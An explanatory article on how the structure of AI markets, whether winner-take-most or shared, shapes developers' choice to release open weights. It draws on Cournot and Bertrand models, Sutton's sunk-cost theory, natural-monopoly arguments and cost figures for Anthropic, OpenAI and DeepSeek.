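# Winner-take-most or shared: how the structure of AI markets affects whether developers open their models

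## What opening a model gives up, and why the market decides how much

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the weights until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can then run the model. Some developers keep the file secret and sell access to these closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or a licensed host. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the file for anyone to download.

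A developer that publishes its model's weights gives competitors something it may have spent billions of dollars to make, and it loses the profit that secrecy would have protected. That profit could be enormous if one firm dominates the market, moderate if a few firms survive and all do well, and close to nothing if customers can swap one model for another without noticing.

### Making and selling a model

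Training is a one-off sunk cost, which the developer cannot recover if the model sells badly. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time) at about $100 million, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) uses a figure of roughly $1.5 billion for 2026, but this is a scenario input rather than an audited cost.

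The training run that produces the finished model is also the smaller part of the expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI did not release. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12%. Anyone who downloads the finished weights benefits from all this spending, including the failed experiments.

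Running the model, which engineers call inference, costs a little each time. Developers charge for it in two main ways. Businesses and programmers usually pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* lists the price of Anthropic's mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5, as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and the stronger Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. Individuals mostly pay a subscription of $20 to $200 a month. Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in 21%.

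A small cost per use still adds up to a large bill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference, against revenue of $4.5 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company took in $17.0 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) points out that some of these contracts oblige the company to pay for years even for capacity it does not use, while many of its customers have made no long-term commitment. So part of what looks like a cost per use is in practice also fixed in advance.

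The developer has to recover its training costs from the margin on each use. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on automation, states the condition under which a supplier will train a model at all:

(price − running cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

Price and running cost are per unit of usage, and the supplier discounts usage that lies far in the future. A real model can fail this condition. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) examines OpenAI's GPT-5, which was the company's flagship for four months in late 2025. OpenAI's products earned about $6 billion in that time, and the computing needed to serve users cost about $4 billion. That left $2 billion, a gross margin (the share of revenue that remains after the direct cost of what the firm sells) of around 30%. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research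 and development, so the left side of the condition was $2 billion and the right side was $5 billion.

These figures are estimates from press reports, and the share of research costs charged to GPT-5 is somewhat arbitrary, since the same work also fed its successors. The shortfall arose from GPT-5's short commercial life, which was short because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Competition can hurt a developer by shortening the time customers want its model, as well as by lowering the price it can charge.

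### Degrees of openness

The least open way of offering a model to the public is paid access. The customer sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer back, but never sees the weights. The developer can change the price, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. With a closed model, Anthropic can cut off customers who break its usage policies. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be doing so, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

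When a model's weights are downloadable, users can run it on their own machines, train it further, or sell access to it. Sacra reports that the American company Cursor built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and that the hosting firm Fireworks sells access to Moonshot's later Kimi K3 from servers in the United States.

A developer can go further and publish the training data and code, so that others can check how it made the model and try to reproduce it. Very few do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The report does describe a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the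 weights, data and training code. Most models called "open source" are therefore more accurately called "open-weight".

Publishing methods is a separate decision from releasing weights. A developer can describe a new training technique and keep the weights private, or release the weights and say little about how it trained the model. Only a firm that can afford to train a large model gains much from a published technique, whereas anybody with enough chips to run the weights can use them. Denain and Wu count publications, along with rumours and the study of a rival's outputs, among the ways a lagging developer can avoid paying to repeat the leader's experiments.

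A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, because users keep their own copies of the file. It can take down the original and change the licence on the next version, but it cannot delete those copies or switch off the machines that run them. A licence may forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find the offenders and take them to court. A developer can still release a closed model later, so a firm that is unsure how the market will turn out has some reason to wait. However, releasing one model does not commit the developer to releasing its successor, and an old model loses commercial value quickly as better ones appear.

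### What secrecy is worth

If a developer publishes the weights of its best model, other companies can host the same model without having a training cost to recover. Any of them can profit at a price slightly above the running cost, and if several of them try, the price will fall towards that cost. The first bracket in the condition above then shrinks towards zero, while the training cost stays the same. The developer has given up rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep a firm in business and which here comes from having a model that rivals lack.

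It does not always lose the whole of it. Many customers would sooner pay the original developer than run a model themselves, because running one is hard. In a 2026 survey that Mozilla conducted with the research firm SlashData, 27% of developers named high computing costs as an obstacle to using open models and 23% named the complexity of deployment. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, raised the list price of its output in August 2026 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, which would make little sense if every customer could get identical service elsewhere at the old price. (It is possible that everyone's costs had gone up.)

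Secrecy is worth only as much as the rent it protects. A developer that expects a large rent for years has a strong reason to keep its weights closed. A developer that expects rivals to match its model within months and undercut it gives up little by publishing the weights. Even modest benefits could then tip the decision, such as goodwill, free improvements from outsiders, or higher sales of another product that people use with the model. Economists have begun to analyze this choice formally, for instance in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). Because the rent lies in the future, the decision depends on a forecast, and two developers with the same model may reasonably choose differently if they forecast the market differently.

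### Measuring concentration

Economists usually use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to summarise how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in per cent. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and approaches zero when there are very many small ones.

In a market with three firms whose shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the index is 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600. If the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. Both markets have three firms, but the first scores higher because squaring gives extra weight to the largest share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 1.5 in the first market and 2.9 in the second.

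Both are very concentrated by the standards of competition law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the 2023 merger guidelines, calls a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. A market of equal firms needs at least six to fall below that threshold, since five score 2,000 and six score 1,667. An industry where training costs billions may never support six equal firms at the frontier, so the legal threshold does little to distinguish a winner-take-most market from a shared one.

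The index has two further limits here. First, it depends on what the shares measure. A cheap model can process a great many tokens for very little money, so current shares of AI usage and of AI revenue may differ considerably. Second, the index measures concentration at a single point in time, whereas in a winner-take-most market one firm, or at most two, keeps most of the profit for a long time. If a different developer held 80% of the market every year, the index would stay at 6,600, but none of them could count on a lasting rent.

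### Two meanings of "shared"

When several developers survive in a market, their profits may be high or low. Each may keep a healthy margin because customers have few alternatives, or because it has found customers who particularly want what it sells. Sevilla and colleagues note that profits in markets with only a few sellers are often high for the first reason, and they see signs of the second in Anthropic's focus on code. Or the developers may compete their margins away, and users benefit from low prices. In the extreme case, known as Bertrand competition, sellers of interchangeable products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer.

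*Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, described something like Bertrand competition in October 2024. By then, fourteen companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their variable costs. Later figures are mixed. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operating margin was 19% in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% in the third, excluding stock-based pay and charitable contributions. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between those quarters. Falling prices alone don't show that margins are shrinking, because cheaper computing can also lower prices.

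The difference determines how much secrecy is worth, but the HHI does not measure it. The figures below are invented and describe a market with revenue of $100 billion a year.

| Outcome | Shares | HHI | Rent as a share of revenue | Largest firm's yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant firm | 80/10/10 | 6,600 | 50% | $40 billion |
| Shared, with healthy margins | 40/30/30 | 3,400 | 30% | $12 billion |
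| Shared, with margins competed away | 40/30/30 | 3,400 | 2% | $0.8 billion |

The two shared markets have the same index, but the rent in one is fifteen times the rent in the other. A developer in the healthy-margin market still has $12 billion a year to protect and would need a good reason to publish its model. In the top row, the winner's larger rent does not necessarily mean a larger expected rent for each contender. A firm with a one-in-four chance of becoming dominant, and next to no rent otherwise, has an expected rent of $10 billion a year, less than the largest firm in the second row gets for certain.

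### Other motives, and three kinds of restraint

Release decisions depend on safety, principle and government aims as well as profit. A developer that fears misuse may keep a model closed, whatever rent it expects from either choice, because it could never recall the weights. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, says that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Some people favour openness on principle. Mozilla, for example, argues that communities should own the tools they depend on. A publicly funded consortium like the Swiss one has no rent to protect, and a state can override a developer's calculation by banning a model the developer would have released. Mozilla reports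 that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

Market structure also affects restraint, meaning a developer's choice to forgo a competitive advantage. A developer can slow its capability research so that more powerful models arrive later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not do this alone and that a slower pace has to apply across the industry. A developer can also withhold a model it has already built from all or most customers and lose the sales. Anthropic partly does this with its Mythos models, which it offers only through restricted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, while selling the same underlying model more widely with stronger safeguards.

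The third act is to refrain from shutting rivals out. INET warns that technology companies which control cloud computing or data could deny competing developers access to them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic for users, and they are in a position to try this because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through their cloud marketplaces, as Nolan reports. They still carry its models, but this is weak evidence of restraint because they are paid to do so.

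A developer that sells access to a closed model is holding on to its advantage, so keeping the weights secret is not in itself restraint. Publishing them gives up an advantage and lets rivals into the market, and it may also speed up everyone else's capability research.

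## Does a very large market make monopoly unstable?

A firm that dominated AI would earn the largest rent, which would give other firms a reason to enter. A second firm might never recover the cost of entry in a small market, but even a modest share of a very large one may cover it, so a monopoly there should not last. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, observe that most theories of competition among a few firms predict that growing demand will bring in new firms and cut the margins of existing ones.

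Two published statements about AI come close to the argument but don't make it. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei predicted three or perhaps four firms. He based this on the high cost of entry and the lack of network effects (a product becoming more valuable to each user as more people use it), not on the size of the market. The blogger tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, argues that if AI reaches superintelligence, even developers with fairly interchangeable models will capture enormous value, because there will be so much of it. This claim is about what developers earn and leaves open how many there will be.

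### Free entry when firms compete on quantity

The usual derivation has two stages. Firms first decide whether to pay an entry cost F, which they cannot recover, and those that pay it then compete. In the Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce while taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles at the level where all output sells.

Suppose demand is P = a − Q/S, where P is the price, Q is total output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and S is the size of the market. Doubling S doubles the quantity customers want at any given price. Every firm has the same running cost c per unit.

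One more unit of output earns a firm P − c, but it also lowers the price of all q units the firm sells by 1/S each. The firm therefore expands until P − c = q/S. With n identical firms, total output is nq, and solving gives:

output per firm: q = S(a − c)/(n + 1)

margin per unit: P − c = (a − c)/(n + 1)

profit per firm: S(a − c)²/(n + 1)²

The profit is simply the output multiplied by the margin. Firms keep entering as long as the next one can expect at least F.

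In an invented example, S(a − c)² is $400 billion and F is $20 billion, with profits added up over the life of the investment.

| Firms in the market | Profit per firm before entry cost | Profit per firm after entry cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| 2 | $44 billion | $24 billion |
| 3 | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| 4 | $16 billion | −$4 billion |

A second firm would earn more than twice its entry cost, so the monopoly would not last. A third firm would also cover its entry cost, but a fourth would not. In this model, a monopoly lasts only while S(a − c)² is between four and nine times the entry cost F, here between $80 billion and $180 billion. Below that range no firm enters, and above it a second firm can enter profitably.

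If the market becomes four times as large and the entry cost stays at $20 billion, the market can support seven firms. Each earns $25 billion, but with an eighth firm each would earn $19.8 billion, which is less than the entry cost. The number of firms grows roughly with the square root of the market's size, because each new firm takes customers from the others and pushes down the price. Going from three firms to seven halves the margin per unit.

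Free entry also limits how far a firm's profit can exceed its entry cost. When a market has room for three firms but not a fourth, each earns at most 56% more than its entry cost. When there is room for only one firm, it earns at most 125% more. If a monopolist earned ten times its entry cost for years, something other than the size of the market would be keeping rivals out.

In the model, competing with the incumbent is easy because the entrant's product is as good and costs the same to make. How close a latecomer to AI can get to that position depends on the cost of catching up. Even with equal rivals, the result relies on F staying constant as the market grows.

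### When the entry cost grows with the market

Suppose the market and the entry cost both become four times as large, to $1.6 trillion and $80 billion. There are still three firms, because the number of firms depends only on the ratio of market size to entry cost. Each now keeps $20 billion after paying its entry cost, instead of $5 billion.

The economist John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), explained why the cost of competing might rise with the size of the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, such as the price of an efficient factory, which is much the same whether the market is large or small. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, usually on advertising or research, to make customers willing to pay more. A better product brings in more revenue in a larger market, so it is worth spending more to have one. Rivals then have to match the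 spending or lose their customers, which raises the cost of competing.

*Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) sets out the theorem behind this. Suppose any firm that spends K times as much on quality as its biggest-spending rival is sure to earn at least a fraction δ of the market's total sales, M. Then the largest firm's share of sales cannot fall below a fixed minimum, however large M becomes.

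Let s be the largest firm's share of the market. No firm can keep spending more than it takes in, so none spends more than sM. A newcomer could outspend them all by spending at most KsM, and it would earn at least δM. If the market has settled down, this move cannot be profitable, so δM is at most KsM. M cancels, so s is at least δ/K whatever the size of the market. For example, if doubling the top rival's spending secured a profit worth 30% of all sales, the largest firm would have at least 15% of the market, whether total sales were $10 billion or $10 trillion.

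This is a minimum, and Ellickson stresses that the theory predicts little about what happens above it. The theorem rules out a market that splits into ever smaller pieces as it grows, but it allows a monopoly or a market with five firms.

Shaked and Sutton (1983), in *Natural Oligopolies*, had already reached a related result for products whose quality all customers rank in the same order. In a large class of such markets, price competition by itself keeps the number of firms small, however low the fixed costs are. The makers of the best products can afford to cut their prices until nobody would buy the worst ones, even at cost. Shaked and Sutton (1987), in *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure*, developed the idea that such an industry stays concentrated no matter how large the economy becomes. The argument works best where quality comes from fixed spending and adds little to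 the cost of each unit. Ellickson's example is the microchip, since a faster chip needs a more expensive factory but need not cost more to make. The argument fits AI models less well because stronger models are often more expensive to run, which leaves room for weaker, cheaper ones.

Having fewer firms does not necessarily make customers worse off. *Some thoughts on the Sutton approach* (Etro, 2014) adds research spending to the Cournot model and finds that the number of firms first rises and then falls as the market grows. Prices fall throughout, even as the number of firms declines, and each firm invests and produces more.

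The cost of a frontier model appears to be climbing in the way Sutton described. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* projects that a frontier training run will cost $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips remain scarce, which is 12 to 25 times its figure for 2026. If entry costs rose by the same factor, the market would have to grow as much to keep the number of firms from falling.

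Costs can also grow faster than the market, as they did in chip manufacturing. According to tmychow, 26 foundries made the advanced chips of the early 2000s, and only three made the equivalent generation in 2020. Demand for chips rose greatly over those years, but the cost of a leading factory rose too, and most firms dropped out. On this basis, tmychow expects AI to consolidate if larger training runs keep producing better models.

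Whether AI spending escalates without limit depends on what the extra money buys. Amodei told Patel that returns to training compute are logarithmic, so each further dollar adds less, and at some point a developer does better to spend it on serving customers or hiring engineers. This suggests a small δ. However, tmychow found that on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, the median model stayed among the five most used for only three weeks. If customers switch that readily to whichever model is slightly better, outspending rivals may win a large part of the market even when it improves the model only a little.

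### Evidence from small towns and supermarkets

Bresnahan and Reiss studied the effect of market size in businesses where the cost of entry is much the same everywhere. They chose 202 isolated American towns, typically county seats in the West, at least 20 miles from any town of 1,000 people and 100 miles from any city of 100,000. They counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers using telephone books and trade directories, and visited some of the towns to check. They then estimated how many people it takes to support one firm, two firms and so on.

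A town needs about 500 people to support its first druggist or tyre dealer, and 700 to 900 to support its first doctor or dentist. If a second firm did not affect competition, a town twice that size would support two. The estimates below show how much the population needed per firm rises with each new entrant, assuming all firms in a trade have the same fixed costs.

| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
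|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Dentists | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Druggists | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Plumbers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Tyre dealers | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

A town needs about three times as many people to support two doctors as to support one, so each of the two needs 56% more people than a lone doctor does. This is probably because the two compete, which makes each patient less profitable. The increase in people needed per firm has mostly disappeared by the fourth firm. Bresnahan and Reiss had prices for only one trade, where they fell with the second and third firms and then levelled off above the prices in a competitive city market. Larger markets therefore ended local monopolies, but the firms that shared those markets kept some margin.

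The method is limited because it uses a single snapshot. Ellison (2022) notes in the lecture slides *Entry* that many of these towns were shrinking, so some firms may have stayed in business where no new firm would have opened. Grant, Kesternich and colleagues show in *Market Size and Competition* that the ratios do not track competition reliably. In the Cournot example above, the ratio is 1.13 for the second firm, 1.19 for the third and 1.17 for the fourth, although margins fall with every entrant. This casts doubt on estimates of how quickly competition levels off in these towns, but not on the finding that larger towns have more firms.

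A supermarket chain in a big city can attract customers by building larger stores with more products, whereas a dentist doesn't need better equipment because the town is bigger. Ellickson compared supermarkets with small grocery stores, which compete mostly on location, across 263 American metropolitan areas in 1972. Among small grocery stores, the four largest firms had 25% of sales on average and 9% in the least concentrated area. Among supermarkets, the four largest had 70% on average and 35% in the least concentrated area. Ellickson estimated that the four largest supermarket firms would keep more than 30% of sales even in an indefinitely large city, and found that this minimum was about the same in 1998.

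A later study, *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* (Ellickson, 2007), divided nearly the whole United States into 51 regional markets. Four to six firms made most of the sales in each market, regardless of its size. Larger markets had more firms, but the additional firms had small market shares and ran lower-quality stores.

AI developers compete on quality, so they resemble the supermarkets more than the dentists. If the pattern carried over, a much larger AI market would have a handful of frontier developers and a growing number of firms with cheaper models. That would be far from a monopoly, but it would lack the steady increase in strong rivals that the simple version of the argument predicts. Supermarkets also get some protection from each other by being spread across a city, which models on servers don't have.

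### Identical products and price competition

In the Cournot model, the second firm makes a profit because neither firm cuts its price to take the other's customers. If two developers instead sell identical models under Bertrand competition, the price falls to the running cost. The second firm then earns nothing instead of $44 billion and loses its $20 billion entry cost.

A firm that foresees this stays out. The monopolist keeps charging the monopoly price and earning $100 billion. If the market becomes four times as large, the monopolist earns $400 billion, but a second firm would still earn nothing, so it does not enter. Bresnahan and Reiss concede in a footnote that with this kind of competition, their own market would be a natural monopoly, meaning one that a single firm can supply most cheaply.

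The monopolist's profit depends on whether the fixed cost is sunk. *Bertrand competition in markets with fixed costs* describes a 1996 result by Chaudhuri for the case where a firm can avoid the fixed cost by not producing. One firm still serves the whole market, but the threat of a rival keeps its price at average cost and its profit at zero. The cost of training is sunk before the first sale, so a dominant developer would have more freedom to charge a high price.

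Competition may be less fierce than this. Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, use a number φ to measure how weak price competition is. It is 0 when firms undercut each other down to cost c, 1 in the Cournot model, and higher when firms collude. They assume that customers spend a fixed total M whatever the price. With N firms, the price is then cN/(N − φ) and each firm earns φM/N².

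If M is again $400 billion and F is $20 billion, the market has room for four firms when φ is 1, two when it is 0.25, and only one when it is 0.1. When φ is 0.1, a second firm becomes viable once customers spend $800 billion. If φ were 0.01, they would have to spend $8 trillion. A large enough market therefore makes room for a second firm whenever φ is above zero, but the required size may be unrealistically large. The argument depends on something keeping rivals from competing away all their profit, and the most obvious candidate is a difference between their products.

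Limited capacity can have the same effect. Kreps and Scheinkman studied firms that choose their capacity before setting prices. Such firms can end up at the Cournot outcome even with identical products, because a firm already selling everything it can produce gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. AI developers also have to order computing capacity well before they know the demand for it. But as Duvall and Ford point out about telephone networks, the result does not hold when firms have capacity to spare. If several developers overestimated demand at once, each would have idle chips and a reason to cut prices. Developers can also move chips from training to serving customers, so their capacity is less fixed than a factory's.

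Chemical producers sell nearly identical goods, and the prediction of a single firm fits their markets poorly. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products. Products with larger markets had more producers, the UCLA Anderson Review reports. So did products with higher sunk costs relative to running costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. This is probably because a firm with an expensive plant and no other use for it stays in business even when returns are poor.

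*Up the Stack* (2026) applies the reasoning about price to AI and predicts that competition will push the price of using a model towards its running cost, leaving little lasting profit for whoever trained it. The market would then be shared, whereas the strict theory predicts a monopoly. The predictions differ because rivals in the theory foresee the price war and never enter, while several AI developers have already spent the money needed to enter. A developer deciding whether to publish its weights would be in a very different position in a shared market than in a monopoly.

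### Amodei's case for three or four firms

Amodei's forecast falls between these outcomes. He told Patel that a small number of AI firms would offer different models and settle into a Cournot equilibrium with margins above zero. He compared AI to cloud computing, where three or four firms survive because entry takes so much capital and expertise. A newcomer with $100 billion to invest would have to bet that it could also learn to do everything the existing firms do. Patel added that its entry would only reduce the profits that attracted it, and Amodei agreed that margins would fall.

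This is an informal statement of the free-entry condition. If entry cost $100 billion, the Cournot model would predict exactly three firms when each earned between $100 billion and $156 billion over the life of the investment. If they earned less, the third firm would not have entered, and if they earned more, a fourth would. This fits Amodei's description of margins as positive but not astronomical. High entry costs alone do not determine the number of firms, because a larger market would support more firms at the same $100 billion entry cost.

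Patel doubted the profits because there were already three leading firms and none was making money. Amodei replied that each model is profitable by itself. In his stylised example, a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run, and it brings in $4 billion. The company still loses money because it is meanwhile spending $10 billion on the next model. Amodei expects the losses to end when training budgets stop multiplying, which they must because the economy cannot grow as fast as computing has.

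The example may be too favorable to developers, given the estimated shortfall on GPT-5. Amodei also runs a company that needs investors to believe in future profits, which is a reason to judge his argument on its merits rather than rely on his confidence.

Patel also objected that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is. He said a firm that stopped improving its model would lose its margin within months, so profits require constant progress. Amodei disagreed, citing entry costs and the differences between models. He said cloud services still earn a margin although they are much alike, while models differ even in the kinds of coding they do well.

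The evidence on those differences is mixed. In 2025, tmychow found that different models led in different uses on OpenRouter, with one of Anthropic's ahead in programming and one of Google's in translation. But tmychow doubts that such niches last, because models have improved mainly through more computing power, which makes them better at most things at once. The OECD calls the AI market highly oligopolistic, yet it counts eight developers offering the best available combinations of quality and price, compared with two developers three years earlier. Each tends to stay in that group for only a few months. Several firms can therefore reach the front, which counts against a monopoly, but their leads are too brief to protect their margins much.

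Amodei raised one argument against his own position. If AI models learn to build AI models, the expertise that keeps newcomers out could spread through the whole economy. In the worked example, cutting the entry cost from $20 billion to $1 billion would make room for nineteen firms, each just covering its cost. Amodei thought the spread of this expertise would turn every industry into a commodity business at the same time, but he expected it to happen well after the arrival of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center".

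Patel suggested that AI might be affected sooner than other industries, because AI research depends especially on raw intelligence, which would be plentiful by then, and because new training methods already spread faster than most technologies. Amodei answered that parts of AI research are not speeding up the way coding is, and that once models build their successors, the whole economy will move at a similar pace.

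But a developer whose best model does the research may keep that model to itself, and its lead would then grow. The entry cost will fall only if outsiders have access to models good enough to build competitive ones, and enough chips to train the new models.

### When someone else pays for entry

The argument so far assumes that each firm must recover its entry cost from its own sales, but some backers have other reasons to fund a developer. A chip maker sells more chips when there are more developers to buy them. A large customer wants lower prices and a second supplier, and a government may want a developer that no foreign state can cut off. According to tmychow, the main funders of frontier developers are large technology companies, most of which have other products to sell.

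In the worked example, the fourth firm would earn $16 billion, which is $4 billion less than its entry cost. Its entry would lower the price and leave customers about $15.5 billion better off in total. A customer that made more than about a quarter of all purchases could therefore cover the whole shortfall and still gain. If all customers were small, each would prefer to let somebody else pay.

If the products are identical and the firms compete on price, the backer has to pay more but can also gain far more. The second firm would earn nothing, so the backer would have to pay the full $20 billion. But the price would fall from the monopoly level to the running cost. That drop is worth $150 billion to customers, so a backer that makes about 13% of purchases would recover its money. The monopolist could try to prevent this by offering that buyer a discount. It would then keep its monopoly but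 lose part of its rent, and smaller customers would still pay the full price.

Investors can unintentionally have a similar effect. If they cannot tell which AI developers will succeed, they may finance more of them than the market can support, and the surplus firms push down prices while they survive. The venture capital firm Sequoia has backed seven AI developers, including OpenAI and xAI, by tmychow's count.

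How long a second producer lasts depends on how soon it has to spend again. A chemical plant can keep producing for decades, whoever paid for it, but a frontier model may lose its customers within months. A backer that wants to keep a second developer at the frontier therefore has to pay for the next model too.

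## How costly it is to catch up with the leader

A second developer's survival depends on how much it costs to match the leader's latest model, regardless of who funds it. Some economists and legal scholars expect this cost to push AI towards natural monopoly. Others think the cost is low for developers willing to catch up a few months later.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

Let C(Q) be the cost of supplying a quantity Q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might divide the output between them,

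C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. High training costs and low running costs seem to produce it. Suppose training a model costs $2 billion and serving one customer over the model's lifetime costs $20.

| Customers | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $4 billion | $6 billion | 50% |
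| 400 million | $10 billion | $12 billion | 20% |
| 2 billion | $42 billion | $44 billion | 5% |

The condition holds in every row because the second firm always adds another $2 billion training run. But the duplication matters much less in the bottom row, where even a slight customer preference for having a choice of model could easily outweigh it. The condition also doesn't determine how many firms there will be, since the Cournot markets in the previous section satisfied it and still had room for three or seven firms.

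The condition can fail when a factory runs out of capacity, since a rival may be able to build the next factory just as cheaply. This applies to the chips that serve customers, but not to the model itself, because a developer can copy the weights onto new machines for almost nothing.

### The case for concentration

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. They have economies of scale because a developer with more users spreads the training cost over all of them. They also have economies of scope because one developer can adapt the same model to law, medicine and programming for less than three developers would spend building their own.

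In a draft from March 2024, Korinek and Vipra (2024) estimated that the cost of training frontier models was growing 3.1-fold a year, a rate that would raise it about thirtyfold in three years. In an article for INET, they estimated that the computing used for these models had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. Costs presumably grew more slowly because computing was getting cheaper. High-quality public text is also running short, which favours companies with large private collections, and few people know how to build a frontier model.

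These trends reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is also growing, which increases that number, according to the summary *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much developers choose to spend, as in Sutton's theory.

OpenAI's early lead did not last. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and OpenAI had most of the market. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that by November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. OpenAI's best model would beat the fourth-ranked developer's only 57.7% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

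Passing the original GPT-4 was easier than catching OpenAI, which had updated the model seven times by then. But the top scores were also close, so the later followers were near the current best models, too. Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce but warned that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, also examined the question in 2024. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, used five criteria: interchangeable products, economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs and network effects. It treated inference, the computing needed to answer users, as a less significant cost than training. That assumption now looks weak, because Anthropic's estimated inference bill in 2025 was about two thirds of its research computing bill.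 When running costs are high, a second training run is a smaller part of the total cost.

### Why following can be cheap

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib reject the natural monopoly argument. They begin with the size of the market, comparing OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion with the cost of GPT-5, which they suppose was $1 billion to train and about $5 billion to run. On these numbers, training costs too little to keep rivals out.

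The comparison leaves out most of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. A newcomer that had to repeat all of that work would need to spend much more to catch up, so the argument depends on how much of the work a newcomer can skip.

Goldstein and Salib next argue that performance follows a power law in training compute, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute. Being slightly worse than the best model is therefore far cheaper than being the best. Suppose a model's errors are proportional to its compute raised to the power −0.05. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would make only 12% more errors, while the leader would need about a million times its current compute to halve its errors.

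Training methods also improve. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves at the same rate, so a competitor can soon build a parallel line cheaply. The comparison slightly understates how hard it is to catch up, because an AI leader keeps replacing its models with better ones, while a railway can run the same line for decades.

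The halving of costs every eight months is also too slow to explain by itself how followers catch up so cheaply. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $710 million to match after four months, $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years. A follower that is four months behind and spends a tenth as much must also be saving money in some other way.

Goldstein and Salib's main example of catching up is DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4. OpenAI said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for V3. Goldstein and Salib put the interval between the two releases at about a year, but it was 21 months. Data from Epoch AI (2026) imply that V3 used about 16% of GPT-4's compute, which is what we would expect after 21 months if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. The rest of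 the difference in dollars probably comes from cheaper computing and from differences in which costs each company counted.

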